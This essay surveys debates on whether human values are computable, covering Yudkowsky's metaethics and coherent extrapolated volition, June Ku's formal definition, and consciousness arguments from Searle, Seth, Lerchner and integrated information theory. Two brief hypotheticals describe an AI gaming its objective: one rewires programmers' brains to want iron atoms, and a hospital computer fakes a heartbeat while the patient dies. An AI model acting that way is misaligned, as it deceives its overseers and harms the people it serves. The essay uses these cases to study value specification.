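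A simple machine could plan by searching forward from the actions it can take, marking every situation it could reach, and backward from situations where the child lives, marking everything that leads to them. It has a plan when the two sets of marks meet. Yudkowsky says chimpanzees can do something similar. They can learn to choose between two keys when one opens the first of five boxes in a chain that ends in food and the other starts a chain that doesn't.

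Yudkowsky thinks that the human sense of "should" is what it feels like to run a procedure of this kind. Instead of the machine's single test, a person has an enormous collection of tests: whether everyone survived, whether people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and so on. The collection also includes the arguments that would change the person's mind if they heard them. Nobody can write it down, because it is too large and people can't observe it directly. In his view, "right" is the name of this computation.

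He denies that this makes morality a matter of opinion. People might perceive every group of objects as having one of five qualities, which are in fact the remainders after dividing the number of objects by five, without knowing any arithmetic. A group of 17 would still have the same quality as a group of 2, and anyone who said otherwise would be wrong. Claims about these qualities can be true or false, even though the objects carry no physical label, because the computation has a definite answer.

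The theory also has to handle changes to the person who does the judging. Suppose someone slips Marta a pill that makes her want to kill people. We could define rightness as a function of two things, a person and an act:

right(Marta after the pill, killing) = yes

Or we could take the function that Marta's brain computes now, give it a name of its own, and apply it to the act alone:

right_M(killing) = no

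Yudkowsky holds that people use the word in the second way. When Marta says, before taking any pill, that killing would be wrong even if she came to want it, she is correct, because right_M does not depend on the later state of her brain. The pill would change what she does and says without changing what is right.

*Morality as Fixed Computation* explains why the distinction matters for AI. Suppose programmers tell an AI to give them what they want, and score it by how strongly they want a thing and how much of it exists. The AI could then alter their brains so that they strongly want iron atoms, which are stable and easy to supply. The essay compares this AI to a calculator that, when someone presses 2, + and 3, works out what it will itself display, so any answer it gives is correct. It compares human morality to a calculator that works out the sum of 2 and 3.

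A reader objected that defining human values by facts from before the AI was switched on would be an easy fix. That would prevent this particular trick, and it closely resembles Yudkowsky's approach of tying "right" to a function fixed in advance. Someone would still have to specify the function.

### Toby Ord's questions

The philosopher Toby Ord pressed Yudkowsky on this in the comments with the example of Mary, who values only her own pleasure but would come to value everyone's if she heard certain arguments. Ord asked whether the question that defines "right" for Mary is about her own pleasure or everyone's.

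Yudkowsky answered that Mary's starting point includes both her present concern and her responsiveness to those arguments. He distinguished this starting point from the values she would reach by reasoning from it, and said that "should" ordinarily refers to those values. For Mary, that may well mean the sum of everyone's pleasure.

The answer is sensible, but it makes the computation much less fixed than it first appeared. Yudkowsky concedes that hearing the same arguments in a different order might lead a person to different values, in which case Mary's starting point doesn't lead to a single set of values. He suggests that an AI could examine many possible orders and see where the results agree.

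Yudkowsky also has to define what counts as an argument. Learning a fact is a legitimate way to change one's mind and swallowing a drug is not, but he treats this as a moral judgment, which belongs to the computation he is trying to define. He recognizes that the definition could be circular: if a person's extrapolated values are whatever they should be according to those same values, the definition either never finishes or permits any answer. So somebody has to specify the first steps in other terms, and he accepts that people could dispute that choice on moral grounds.

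The philosopher G. E. Moore argued that whatever definition of "good" someone proposes, it remains an open question whether the things that fit it really are good. Yudkowsky replies that "right" and the big computation are two names for one thing, and that the question seems open only because nobody can see the computation written out. That could explain why the question seems open, but so could a rival theory on which people have not yet discovered which definition is true, so the explanation is not evidence that "right" and the computation are the same thing.

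Several readers thought the position was relativism, because no person's computation is more correct than another's except by its own standards. Yudkowsky does accept that no moral argument would persuade every possible mind. He expects people's computations to overlap a good deal with one another, but not at all with that of a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. He uses "right" to refer to the human computation, so he doesn't conclude that the machine, which is computing something else, is right by its own standards.

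This gives values more authority than the account based on reward does. Marta can judge her envy by everything else she cares about and decide to ignore it, and she can judge any innate drive the same way. But she can't step outside all of her values to justify them. Yudkowsky argues in *Could Anything Be Right?* that this is impossible because a mind with no starting computation could not even decide to think about morality. A moral realist could accept this and still insist that some starting points are better than others, since realists already think that a person may reason carefully from bad premises.

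Hambly and Yeo (2025), in *Against metasemantics-first moral epistemology*, oppose justifying claims about what is right or wrong with a theory of what moral words refer to. Yudkowsky partly agrees in practice. He says his theory can't settle moral debates unless someone builds an AI to carry out the computation, and that until then people should go back to arguing as they did before.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

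*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) had already described what such an AI might compute. It starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Giving Fred box A would satisfy his request but not his *volition*, Yudkowsky's term for roughly what Fred would choose if he understood the situation.

The AI would use all its information about Fred's brain to work out what he would want if he knew more, thought faster, and were more the person he wishes he were. For example, if Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but would be horrified once his hatred had faded, then killing Steve is not part of his volition. The AI would also work out what Fred would want if he had "grown up farther together" with other people, because someone who developed his ideals alone in a padded cell would be a poor guide to what Fred would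 come to think among other people.

The result becomes less trustworthy the further the AI extrapolates, and Yudkowsky names three ways it can go wrong. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when Fred might end up wanting any of several incompatible things. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, such as wanting a banana only when he doesn't have one. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now.

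The AI would then combine the volitions of all living people and act only where they cohere. A strong, clear preference among 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one among 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent an outcome than to bring one about, since a distant future self is more credible when it warns against something than when it recommends something nobody can understand.

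He already called the essay obsolete when he published it, and had decided that rules like these should probably not be built in at the start. Instead, the AI would first have to find out what procedure people would want it to use, which might be completely different from these rules.

All of this assumes that a program can predict human moral judgments. If those judgments depend on something in carbon that no silicon machine can match, Yudkowsky expects the attempt to fail "early, visibly, and harmlessly", because the predictions would be wrong. Errors about judgments people actually make would be visible, since someone can ask Fred what he thinks. But nobody can ask him what he would think after a thousand years of reflection, so a program could predict today's opinions perfectly and still be wrong about his ideals without anyone noticing.

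A later page, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, is more cautious and treats the proposal as far too difficult for the first advanced AI. It also considers what to do if the volitions fail to cohere. People may never agree about pizza toppings, and an AI could leave that alone, but if the calculation found no agreement even about not being killed, the page advises suspecting the method of extrapolation. That seems reasonable in such an extreme case, but programmers who keep revising the method until they like the answer are no longer learning anything from it. The page acknowledges this problem and warns that after a dozen attempts, the one that passed would probably be the first whose flaws were hidden.

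### June Ku's formal definition

Yudkowsky left the extrapolation, the central step of his proposal, as "something complicated". June Ku, a programmer with a background in academic philosophy, tried to write it out in full. Her *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019) presents a program that takes a complete causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it, and produces a goal for an AI. The program is a definition that nobody could run, because it assumes unlimited computing power.

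The program first looks for the decision algorithm that a brain implements, described in terms of beliefs and preferences. This requires a mapping, f, from states of the brain to states of the algorithm. If s is the present state of Marta's brain, T gives the brain's next state and D gives the algorithm's next state, then the condition is roughly

f(T(s)) = D(f(s))

For example, we might interpret the current state of her neurons as the belief that the river is rising and the wish to keep her car dry, and calculate that someone with this belief and wish would move the car. Or we might let the neurons run and interpret what they do next. Both methods must give the same decision. Many algorithms could pass this test, so Ku prefers those that summarise the brain's behaviour briefly, explain as much of it as possible, and make the person's beliefs coherent and their choices effective.

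The program then works out what the person's thoughts are about. Ku starts with sensations, which she holds refer to their own occurrence, and builds up to thoughts about the outside world, such as "whatever is causing these sensations".

Ku uses Marta's *higher-order* standards, by which she decides what to value and how to make decisions, to get from her present values to better ones. The program simulates every way Marta might go on from here. It then combines the values of all these future Martas, giving more weight to those that are likelier, that better satisfy her own standards, and that have not drifted away from who she is for unrelated reasons. Finally, a rule called a social welfare function combines the results for all the brains. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* outlines this procedure.

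When a reader doubted that anyone knew how to compute all this, Ku asked which function was the problem. The only uncomputable part she knew of was Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, and she thought a finite approximation could replace it. If she is right, her definition makes idealised values computable in principle, though she described the computation required as "super-duper exponentially exponential". Around 42% of her procedures had automated tests, mostly the easier ones.

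Readers also asked how the program could distinguish a distortion from a genuine value, since people may disagree about whether something is a bias or a taste. Ku replied that a change in someone's values is a distortion if it comes from anything other than satisfying their own higher-order standards. If Marta grew contemptuous of the other volunteers because her contempt impressed the mayor, the program would give that change little weight. Another reader pointed out that many people want to protect their moral views from further reflection. Ku answered that this wish matters only if the standards they implicitly use when reflecting support it.

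But some people's standards might endorse it. Yudkowsky considered religious fundamentalists who value never changing. He said that responding to facts is always valid, but admitted that this was his own moral judgment. Ku doesn't have to make that judgment, because she stays neutral about what people's higher-order standards are, but this means her program might return a fundamentalist's present opinions almost unchanged.

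A harder objection came up in the discussion of Ku's 2021 talk. A thermostat's metal spring bends with temperature and closes a switch, but whether the device is "trying" to warm or cool the room depends on whether the switch is wired to a heater or an air conditioner. Desires might likewise depend on what the brain is connected to. Ku replied that a brain's way of reasoning determines what its thoughts would refer to in any given surroundings, and its actual surroundings determine what they do refer to. If Ku is wrong, the computation in Marta's brain does not by itself realise her values, and a perfect model of her neurons would not fully capture them. Ku's critic also asked by whose standards one interpretation of a brain explains it better than another, which is a problem for anyone who infers values from data.

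### Whose computation counts

Even if Ku's program works for each person, an AI still has to be told whose values to combine, and the theory that "right" names a computation doesn't help much with that. On this theory, Marta means her own computation when she says "right". If her computation includes a concern for treating other people fairly, she has a reason to count theirs too, but that reason comes from what she values, not from what the word means.

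Yudkowsky chose to include every human now alive, with no extra weight for the programmers. Arbital defends this mainly as fair and as a natural point of agreement for people who might otherwise fight over control. It argues that other mammals needn't be included because the AI will protect animals if enough people would want that after reflection. But the same argument could justify including only the programmers and trusting their extrapolated values to look after everyone else. Arbital admits this, and distinguishes the cases partly by pointing out that mammals aren't sponsoring the project and won't be angry at being left out. It makes a similar point about the dead. These are sensible considerations for keeping the peace, but they would hardly satisfy someone who thinks animals have a right to be counted.

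A commenter on the page suggested several alternatives, including weighting people by their current influence, counting everyone who has ever lived, and counting future generations, but doubted that any one of them was the obvious choice. Giving everybody an equal share would also greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs.

The rule for combining values matters as much as the list of people. One proposal lets representatives of different views bargain, and if they fail to agree, picks one at random to decide everything. Thomas Cederborg noticed that this could be disastrous. Suppose that 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. The expected value of the random draw is then

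0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

This is worse than no future at all, so the other 99% would concede almost anything to avoid the draw. Yudkowsky accepted the objection in 2023. He added that anyone who could not reliably spot such a problem was not smart enough to implement the proposal, and that this might include him.

Ku's program also requires these choices. It counts only adult brains, whereas Arbital would include very young children. A reader of her outline noticed that the social compromise can change depending on how finely the program divides the possible outcomes, even if nobody's preferences change.

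## The case that a mind needs more than computation

Chalmers's argument requires the premise that a system's mental properties depend only on its pattern of causes and effects. Most critics of computationalism reject this premise, but they disagree about what a program would lack. Some say understanding, others say experience, and a few say that no program could even do everything people do.

### The Chinese room

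In his 1980 paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle imagined sitting in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and he matches the shapes against the rule book and passes out the characters it specifies. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's.

1. A program is a set of rules for manipulating symbols by their shape.
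2. Searle follows such rules perfectly and understands no Chinese.
3. So running a program is not enough for understanding.

According to the *systems reply*, the conclusion doesn't follow because Searle is only one part of what runs the program. The whole system, including the rule book and the scratch paper, might understand Chinese even though he doesn't, just as a Chinese speaker understands it even though no single neuron in her head does. Searle answered that if he memorised the rules and worked outdoors, the whole system would be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

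But the system might contain a second mind. Suppose the rules describe a woman in Chengdu who loves chess. If someone asks Searle in English whether he plays chess, he says no, but if they ask in Chinese, the reply is a lively account of last week's game. Searle's ignorance of Chinese is good evidence that the person answering in English doesn't understand it, but much weaker evidence about whether someone else is answering in Chinese.

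If the rules in Searle's memory described a brain neuron by neuron, and he updated one neuron per second, he would need about 3,000 years to update them all once. Intuitions about a man shuffling cards are weak evidence about such a system, even if a second mind in one man's memory sounds absurd.

Chalmers objected to the first premise as well. A program on paper is only symbols, but a running program is a physical process with causes and effects. A recipe is also only symbols, which aren't crumbly, but following it can produce a crumbly cake.

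Other critics suggested putting the program in a robot, so that cameras and limbs would connect its symbols to the world. *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) endorses Searle's answer that a camera only supplies more symbols, and that asking for one concedes that symbol manipulation isn't enough. The second point is fair against someone who thinks the program alone supplies all meaning, but it has little force against Chalmers, who already allows that some mental properties depend partly on a person's surroundings.

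Searle believed that some machines can think. He regarded the brain as one, and said that another machine could think if it had causal powers equivalent to the brain's. He did not say in any detail what those powers are, and much of the later work is an attempt to specify them.

### The simulated storm

Searle also remarked that nobody supposes "a computer simulation of a rainstorm will leave us all drenched". On this view, a simulation reproduces the form of a process but not the process itself, so a simulated brain would not think or feel.

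Chalmers's answer about hurricanes also applies to rainstorms. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth points out that simulating something produces it when the thing is itself a computation. A simulated pocket calculator really adds, for example, and a mind might be more like a calculator than a rainstorm.

Some defenders of simulated minds reply that a simulated storm would feel wet to simulated people. Seth rejects this because it assumes that the simulated people feel anything. He is right, but treating the storm as proof that they feel nothing also assumes the conclusion.

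### The abstraction fallacy

In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Alexander Lerchner (2026) tries to settle the matter by asking what computation is, without relying on a theory of consciousness. He works at Google DeepMind but does not speak for the company (PPC Land, *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious*, 2026).

Lerchner's argument starts from the difference between a voltage and a symbol. Physics may make a transistor settle near 5 volts, but it doesn't make that voltage a "1". Someone has to decide which range of voltages counts as the same symbol. If 2.0 and 2.1 volts both count as "0", a change from one to the other is a physical event that makes no difference to the computation. Lerchner calls the person who sorts physical states into symbols a *mapmaker*.

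1. A physical process counts as a computation only if a mapmaker sorts its states into symbols.
2. A mapmaker needs concepts, and concepts come from experience.
3. So computation presupposes a being with experiences and cannot be what produces experience.

The "abstraction fallacy" means mistaking the mapmaker's description for part of the physics. Bishop and Nasuto illustrate the first premise with a gate that outputs 5 volts when both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. The gate computes "and" if 5 volts means "true", but "or" if 0 volts means "true".

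The example shows that the labels depend on an observer. But the output is high exactly when both inputs are high, whatever anyone calls the voltages, and Chalmers's account of implementation is about causal patterns of this kind. A computationalist can therefore define the computation by the pattern instead of the labels. Searle raised the further question of whether physics singles out one such pattern when he suggested that a wall could run a word processor.

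The step to the conclusion is also doubtful. Only a being with concepts can describe digestion, but stomachs digested food long before anyone described it. Lerchner would say that digestion is a physical process and computation is only a description, but computationalists deny that computation is only a description.

He also argues that a computed pain would cause nothing by being painful. A logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, and it would switch the same way whatever its symbols meant. But neurons also fire because voltages cross thresholds. If Marta's pain still has effects, that must be because it is itself a physical process in her brain, and a computationalist can say that a computed pain is likewise a physical process in the chip.

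Lerchner extends his argument to robots. A robot's sensors turn heat into a voltage and the voltage into a number, and the program works only with numbers. Marta's cortex has no direct contact with heat either; it receives only nerve signals. For Lerchner, the difference is that a living brain's physical makeup gives rise to experience. This relies on a claim about what consciousness depends on, and he hoped to avoid making one.

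### From maps to metabolism

Bishop and Nasuto trace this argument to Alfred Korzybski's 1933 dictum that the map is not the territory. They also find it in Searle and in the later Putnam, who gave up his own functionalism in 1988. They illustrate it with a chess program that could equally control a strip of coloured lights in an art gallery, where nobody would say it was playing chess.

Their own view, which they call *metabolic physicalism*, is that consciousness depends on physical processes by which a system keeps making and repairing itself. The view rejects computationalism but is still physicalist, so it doesn't require a soul. Hunger matters to an animal because it will die if it doesn't eat, whereas a robot's low-battery signal matters only to whoever wants the robot to work. Like Lerchner, they allow that an artificial system might have the right physical processes.

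One of Bishop and Nasuto's examples is *Stentor coeruleus*, a single-celled organism that contracts when something touches it. After repeated touches it contracts less often, because it has chemically modified its own receptors. Bishop and Nasuto hold that this chemical change is the learning, and that no program is involved. But we can also state what it learns as a rule, "respond less after each harmless touch", without mentioning chemistry, so computationalists can cite the same example to support their view.

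They also describe a robot controlled by a culture of living rat neurons, which showed no sign of understanding or agency. They conclude that neurons aren't enough without a whole self-maintaining organism. But almost anyone would have expected this result, since the culture also wasn't organised anything like a rat's brain.

Bishop and Nasuto's most ambitious support comes from the mathematical biologists Robert Rosen and Aloisius Louie. A living cell makes the parts that make the cell. Rosen and Louie argue that this loop is either completely closed or not closed at all, so nobody could create it by gradually adding parts to a machine. Even if their mathematics is correct, it is about what makes something alive, so Bishop and Nasuto still need the premise that only such systems have experiences.

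### Biological naturalism

Seth makes a more cautious case, based on the details of brains, that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He calls this view *biological naturalism*, a name Searle used for his own view that consciousness is a higher-level feature of processes in the brain. Seth doesn't claim to have proved his view, and he allows that life might not have to be based on carbon.

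He mainly argues that what a brain does can't be cleanly separated from what it is. Engineers design computers so that the same software runs on different hardware, but no evolutionary pressure kept the two separate in brains. Nitric oxide, for example, carries signals between neurons by diffusing straight through cell membranes, so a silicon replacement would need to detect it in a huge number of places. Some neurons also appear to fire both to send signals and to prevent a build-up of chemicals that would damage them.

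This affects Chalmers's replacement argument, which assumes that a chip can respond exactly as a neuron does. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, whom Seth cites, thinks that replacing living parts with silicon would inevitably change how the brain works and how the person behaves. If so, we would no longer be comparing two systems with the same organisation.

Seth also has a theory of why experience would be tied to life. He thinks perception is the brain's best guess about what is causing its sensory signals. Some of these guesses concern the inside of the body and serve mainly to keep things like blood pressure within safe limits. He thinks emotions are experiences of this regulation, and that it continues down to single cells. Cells constantly rebuild themselves, and a computer does not regulate or rebuild itself in this way.

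A computationalist can answer that Seth has shown only that a program may need to simulate the brain in very fine detail. Programmers could include nitric oxide and the damaging chemicals, and if the laws of physics are computable, they could keep adding detail. Seth would say that the result is still a simulation, which is certain to be conscious only if computation is enough for consciousness. So the biological details he cites weaken the case that a crude simulation of the brain would be conscious, but they don't settle whether a perfect one would be.

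Sustaining a mind is also different from being part of one. Marta can't think without oxygen, yet few people would call breathing a part of thought. Cleaning up chemicals might likewise support thought without being part of it. Seth finds it "myopic" to treat all this activity as mere support for computation. That is a reasonable judgment about plausibility, but his examples don't establish it.

Ned Block distinguishes a state's *computational role*, which is what it does in the processing, from its *realiser*, which is the physical mechanism that does it. A brass ticket machine and a silicon one have states with the same roles, but only the brass one tarnishes. In 2025 Block argued that consciousness might similarly depend on particular biological realisers. He pointed out that an advanced AI system may be a better candidate for consciousness than a very simple animal if roles matter, but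 the reverse may be true if realisers matter.

Human beings have both the functional roles and the biological parts that realise them, so our own case cannot show which matters. Chalmers's replacement argument was meant to settle this. Seth notes Block's objection that the argument begs the question, because if experience depends on neurons, it would change as surgeons replaced them, and the patient might not notice. The objection challenges the premise, already found weak above, that the patient would notice. But Block has not identified which biological mechanism matters or why, so his distinction between roles and realisers is more a reason for doubt than a rival theory.

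### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi began to develop in the early 2000s, attributes consciousness to physical causes without requiring life. It holds that a system is conscious to the extent that its parts constrain one another as a whole. Φ ("phi") measures this extent. It is roughly how much of the system's power over its own past and future states would be lost if the system were cut in two where the cut would do the least damage. A system that can be split into independent parts has a Φ of zero.

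On this theory, consciousness depends on how the hardware is connected. An ordinary computer has the same circuits whether it is simulating Marta's brain or calculating a payroll, and those circuits do not form an integrated whole as her neurons do. Findlay and colleagues argued in 2024 that a computer could perfectly simulate another system's function without having the same experience (reported in Kanai and Ma, *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, 2026). But a chip whose physical connections resembled those of a brain might be conscious, so the theory does not imply that consciousness requires biology.

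One serious objection to integrated information theory came from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who showed in 2014 that a large enough grid of very simple logic gates would have a higher Φ than a human brain, even if the grid did nothing interesting. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious, which many people take as a reason to reject the theory.

The other objection concerns evidence. A network without loops can produce the same outputs as a network with loops over a fixed period. The theory assigns the loop-free network a Φ of zero, which means it isn't conscious. Yet if the network with loops reports seeing red, so does the loop-free one, and no experiment that relies on reports could show that only the network with loops is conscious. Defenders answer that they derive the theory from features of experience itself, such as its unity. The theory then depends heavily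 on whether they have translated those features correctly into facts about causes.

### A reply from intrinsic organisation

Kanai and Ma accept that describing a machine from outside could not make it conscious. Their *intrinsic computational functionalism* holds that if consciousness is computational, it depends on computations that a system performs through its own causes and effects. The states involved must affect how the system behaves, and the pattern of causes and effects must hold even when someone interferes with the system.

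Their example is a system with two internal values, x and y, each either 0 or 1. At every step, x takes the old value of y, and y becomes 1 if exactly one of the old x and the current input is 1, and 0 otherwise. The output is x. If both values start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0, 0, 0, the outputs, including the initial one, are 0, 0, 1, 0, 1.

Three machines could produce these outputs. The first updates two memory cells at every step. The second uses a separate pair of components for each step. The third is a table that lists the right output for every sequence of inputs. Someone who wants to hold y at 0 in the first machine only has to hold one cell, and the output then stays at 0. In the second machine they would have to hold a different component at every step, and the table may have no component to hold. Kanai and Ma conclude that only the first machine has the original system's internal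 organisation. Their conclusion also excludes spreadsheets like Pelczar's, which match a brain region's outputs but not its internal organisation.

Their main result is that if experience depends only on this kind of organisation, then anything with the same organisation has the same experience, even a simulation. They don't claim that every simulation has this organisation, or that any present computer does. But they conclude that anyone who denies that a simulated brain is conscious has to name a relevant structure that the simulation lacks.

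This is a good answer to the saying about storms and to much of Lerchner's argument. Kanai's slogan for the view, quoted by Bishop and Nasuto, is "A map needs a mapmaker. A mechanism does not." The answer is less effective against Seth and Block, who deny that this kind of organisation is enough. Proponents of integrated information theory can also meet the challenge, by pointing to the physical integration that an ordinary computer lacks.

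Bishop and Nasuto have two answers to Kanai. The first is that "the right organisation" describes a type of system, and someone still has to decide which systems belong to that type. But the same argument seems to apply to storms, and a storm can soak people even if nobody has decided what counts as a storm. Their second answer is better. Two systems could have the same pattern of causes although only one of them has to keep itself alive, so only that one has anything at stake. This identifies a missing property but doesn't explain why experience should require it.

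### Gödel's theorem

Everyone discussed so far can accept that a program might behave just as a person does. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that none could, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994.

One argument that a mind needs more than computation relies on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem applies to any formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, where a formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules that a program could apply. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G about numbers that is true exactly when F does not prove it. If F is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction, then F does not prove G, so G is true.

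Suppose that F captures everything a certain mathematician could ever prove. Lucas argues that she can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true, although F cannot prove it. So F did not capture everything she could prove. The same argument works against any other system, so Lucas concludes that her mind is not a machine.

The standard reply, which Putnam gave in 1960, is that she has shown less than Lucas thinks. What she can prove is

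if F is consistent, then G

and F can prove this too. To go further and assert G, she has to know that F is consistent. If F really described all her mathematical reasoning, it would be immensely complicated, and she would have no obvious way to check it. Even experts can be wrong about much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege trusted the axioms on which he based arithmetic until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902.

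Penrose answers that the mathematical community can recognise some methods as beyond doubt, even if individuals make mistakes. But that doesn't show that the community could recognise a complete description of its own methods as consistent, so the argument from Gödel gives little reason to think that people can do something that programs cannot. Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff also proposed that quantum processes inside neurons go beyond computation. Bishop and Nasuto are sympathetic to the proposal's aims but call it highly contested.

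### What this leaves open about values

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) sorts 14 objections to consciousness in digital machines. It separates objections to computational functionalism from claims that digital consciousness is impossible, because neither implies the other. Someone could believe that consciousness is a computation that only an analogue device can perform, or that computation isn't enough but some digital hardware has whatever else is necessary. The philosopher Ron Chrisley makes a similar point in an example that Bishop and Nasuto discuss, where driving a McLaren isn't enough to win a Grand Prix but McLarens can still win.

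For a question about values, it matters more what each argument says a program would lack.

| Argument | What a program would lack | Could it still match Marta's verdicts? |
|---|---|---|
| Lucas and Penrose | Some intelligent behaviour | Perhaps not, if they turned on such abilities |
| Chinese room | Understanding | Yes |
| Abstraction fallacy | Experience | Yes |
| Metabolic physicalism | Experience, and with it understanding | Yes |
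| Biological naturalism | Experience | Probably |
| Block's realisers | Experience | Yes |
| Integrated information theory | Experience | Yes |

Searle's room gives perfect answers in Chinese, so he could hardly object to a program that gave Marta's answers about the river. Lerchner expects highly capable AGI that feels nothing. Seth thinks intelligence is a matter of what a system does, so a good enough simulation of it may count as real intelligence, but he allows that some biological forms of intelligence might always be impossible to simulate.

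Most of the recent arguments therefore don't settle whether Marta's values are computable or whether someone could recover them from data. They bear more directly on whether a machine could reproduce her values, since something that felt nothing when a river was poisoned may seem unable to care about the river. Some philosophers add that caring requires a living body. The arguments could also matter to whether computation realises her values, if part of what she values is how things feel.

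Both conclusions need the further premise that valuing something requires experience. Marta still values the river during dreamless sleep, so valuing it can't require her to feel anything at that moment. Perhaps it requires that she be able to feel something when she wakes up, but an argument about consciousness alone cannot establish that.

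## The case that values cannot be captured

Some critics make arguments about values that don't rely on any theory of consciousness. One group says that nobody can care about anything without having something to lose, and that a program has nothing to lose. Another says that a good judge of what matters knows more than any set of rules contains. These arguments are independent, because a machine might predict all of Marta's verdicts without caring about anything, or care deeply about the river and still judge very badly what to do for it.

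### Computers that don't give a damn

In 1979 the philosopher John Haugeland wrote that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". He was writing about language, and thought that people can follow a story about guilt or failure only because guilt and failure matter in their own lives. Slides from the Topos Institute (2025) pair his remark with the computer scientist Terry Winograd's suggestion to build machines that support human care, which doesn't require the machines themselves to care.

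In a later interview, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, Haugeland made responsibility the defining feature of human intelligence. A responsible person can decide between what she was told to do and what she ought to do, and gives up a theory that observation contradicts. *Haugeland's understanding* (2025) applies his ideas to large language models and treats care and responsibility as conditions for understanding anything.

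Programs in 1979 could barely follow a children's story, but language models can now discuss whole novels. If Haugeland was right that computers don't understand language because they don't give a damn, then these models do this without understanding, and caring makes less difference to performance than his remark suggests. His point is more convincing about values. The fact that a language model can explain why a river matters doesn't show that the model cares about the river.

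In *Who cares about a computation?*, the mathematician David Spivak (2026) provisionally defines caring about something as seeing a possibility for it, such as a happy life for a child, and staying faithful to that possibility even when one's measurements or goals turn out to be wrong. Suppose a hospital puts a computer in charge of a patient and defines success as detecting a heartbeat. The computer might install a device that plays heartbeat sounds while the patient dies. A nurse who cared would hear the device and rush to the bed. In Spivak's view, no objective fully describes what she is trying to look after, so her advantage over the computer is not a better objective.

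Spivak says that present computers do not care, and mentions that a language model's work deteriorates when he stops supervising it. This is weak evidence, since a devoted but forgetful assistant would have the same problem. But he expects that someone will invent "careputers", and allows that a program could in principle take responsibility for the servers it runs on. The program would have to be bothered by their decay, not just track it, and fixing them would have to be the easiest way to stop being bothered. He says he doesn't know how to specify this.

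### Something to lose

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio (2019) suggest that caring about things might come from *homeostasis*, the regulation of the body's internal states. They object that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, as researchers often do, leaves out whose goals they are. A living thing has its own goal, staying alive, and pursues it through homeostasis. Much like Seth, they hold that feelings are the mental expression of how this regulation is going.

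Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* quotes Man and Damasio's view that today's robots have no feelings because nobody designed them to represent their own internal state in a way they could experience. They therefore propose robots that regulate themselves as organisms do, using soft materials. A soft skin that can tear and sense the tear gives a robot a condition to maintain. They claim only that such a machine *might* come to care about what it does. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) asks how a robot with a low battery differs from a robot that feels bad about its low battery. It suggests that in people a brain region called the insula may label bodily states as good or bad and pass the label on. A program could do that too, so the difference is easy to build if feeling bad consists only of such a label, but the suggestion doesn't identify what else feeling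 bad might involve.

Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven tried a small version of the idea in software. In *Need is All You Need* (2022), a neural network learned to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing, and what it recognised could raise or lower its own learning rate. Mistakes could therefore damage its ability to learn. When they kept changing which label went with which picture, the vulnerable network adapted better than an ordinary one, and its advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest.

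So vulnerability can help a learner. But the network ran on an ordinary computer, and the only thing at risk was the value of a number. If that counts as a stake, then a program can have one, and if it doesn't, the experiment is about adaptability rather than caring.

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, who include Damasio, describe the idea in the terms of reinforcement learning. An agent is *sensitive* to a state of the world if that state can change how it senses, chooses or acts. It is *mortal* if it can enter a state from which it can never act again and from which nobody will reset it. To stay out of such states for a long time, it needs *empowerment*, roughly the range of futures it can bring about. In the simplest case, where every action has a certain result, this is

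empowerment = log₂(number of different outcomes the agent can choose among)

An agent that can choose among eight outcomes has an empowerment of 3. If an injury leaves it only two, its empowerment falls to 1. If it dies, only one outcome is possible, so its empowerment is 0.

Christov-Moore and colleagues think an agent of this kind could also come to care for others. Other agents can widen or narrow its future options, so it benefits from protecting those it depends on. Its model of itself may even expand to include others who coordinate with it reliably. This explains loyalty to a useful partner well. But Marta cared for patients who had days to live and could do nothing for her future options, and many were strangers she had never coordinated with. Christov-Moore and colleagues outline a way to study the idea, so it may explain more than it seems to.

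They also grant that ordinary simulated agents already have a formal degree of embodiment, because the agents' surroundings change the settings that govern how they act. All these researchers want to build machines with something to lose. Anyone who concludes that no machine could care needs a further reason to think that an engineered stake isn't real.

### Why relevance might not be computed

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue in *Naturalizing relevance realization* that motivation ultimately comes from being fragile and mortal, and that an algorithm has only the purposes somebody gave it. This resembles Seth's claim that only living things are conscious, but it is about goals, and they apply it even to bacteria.

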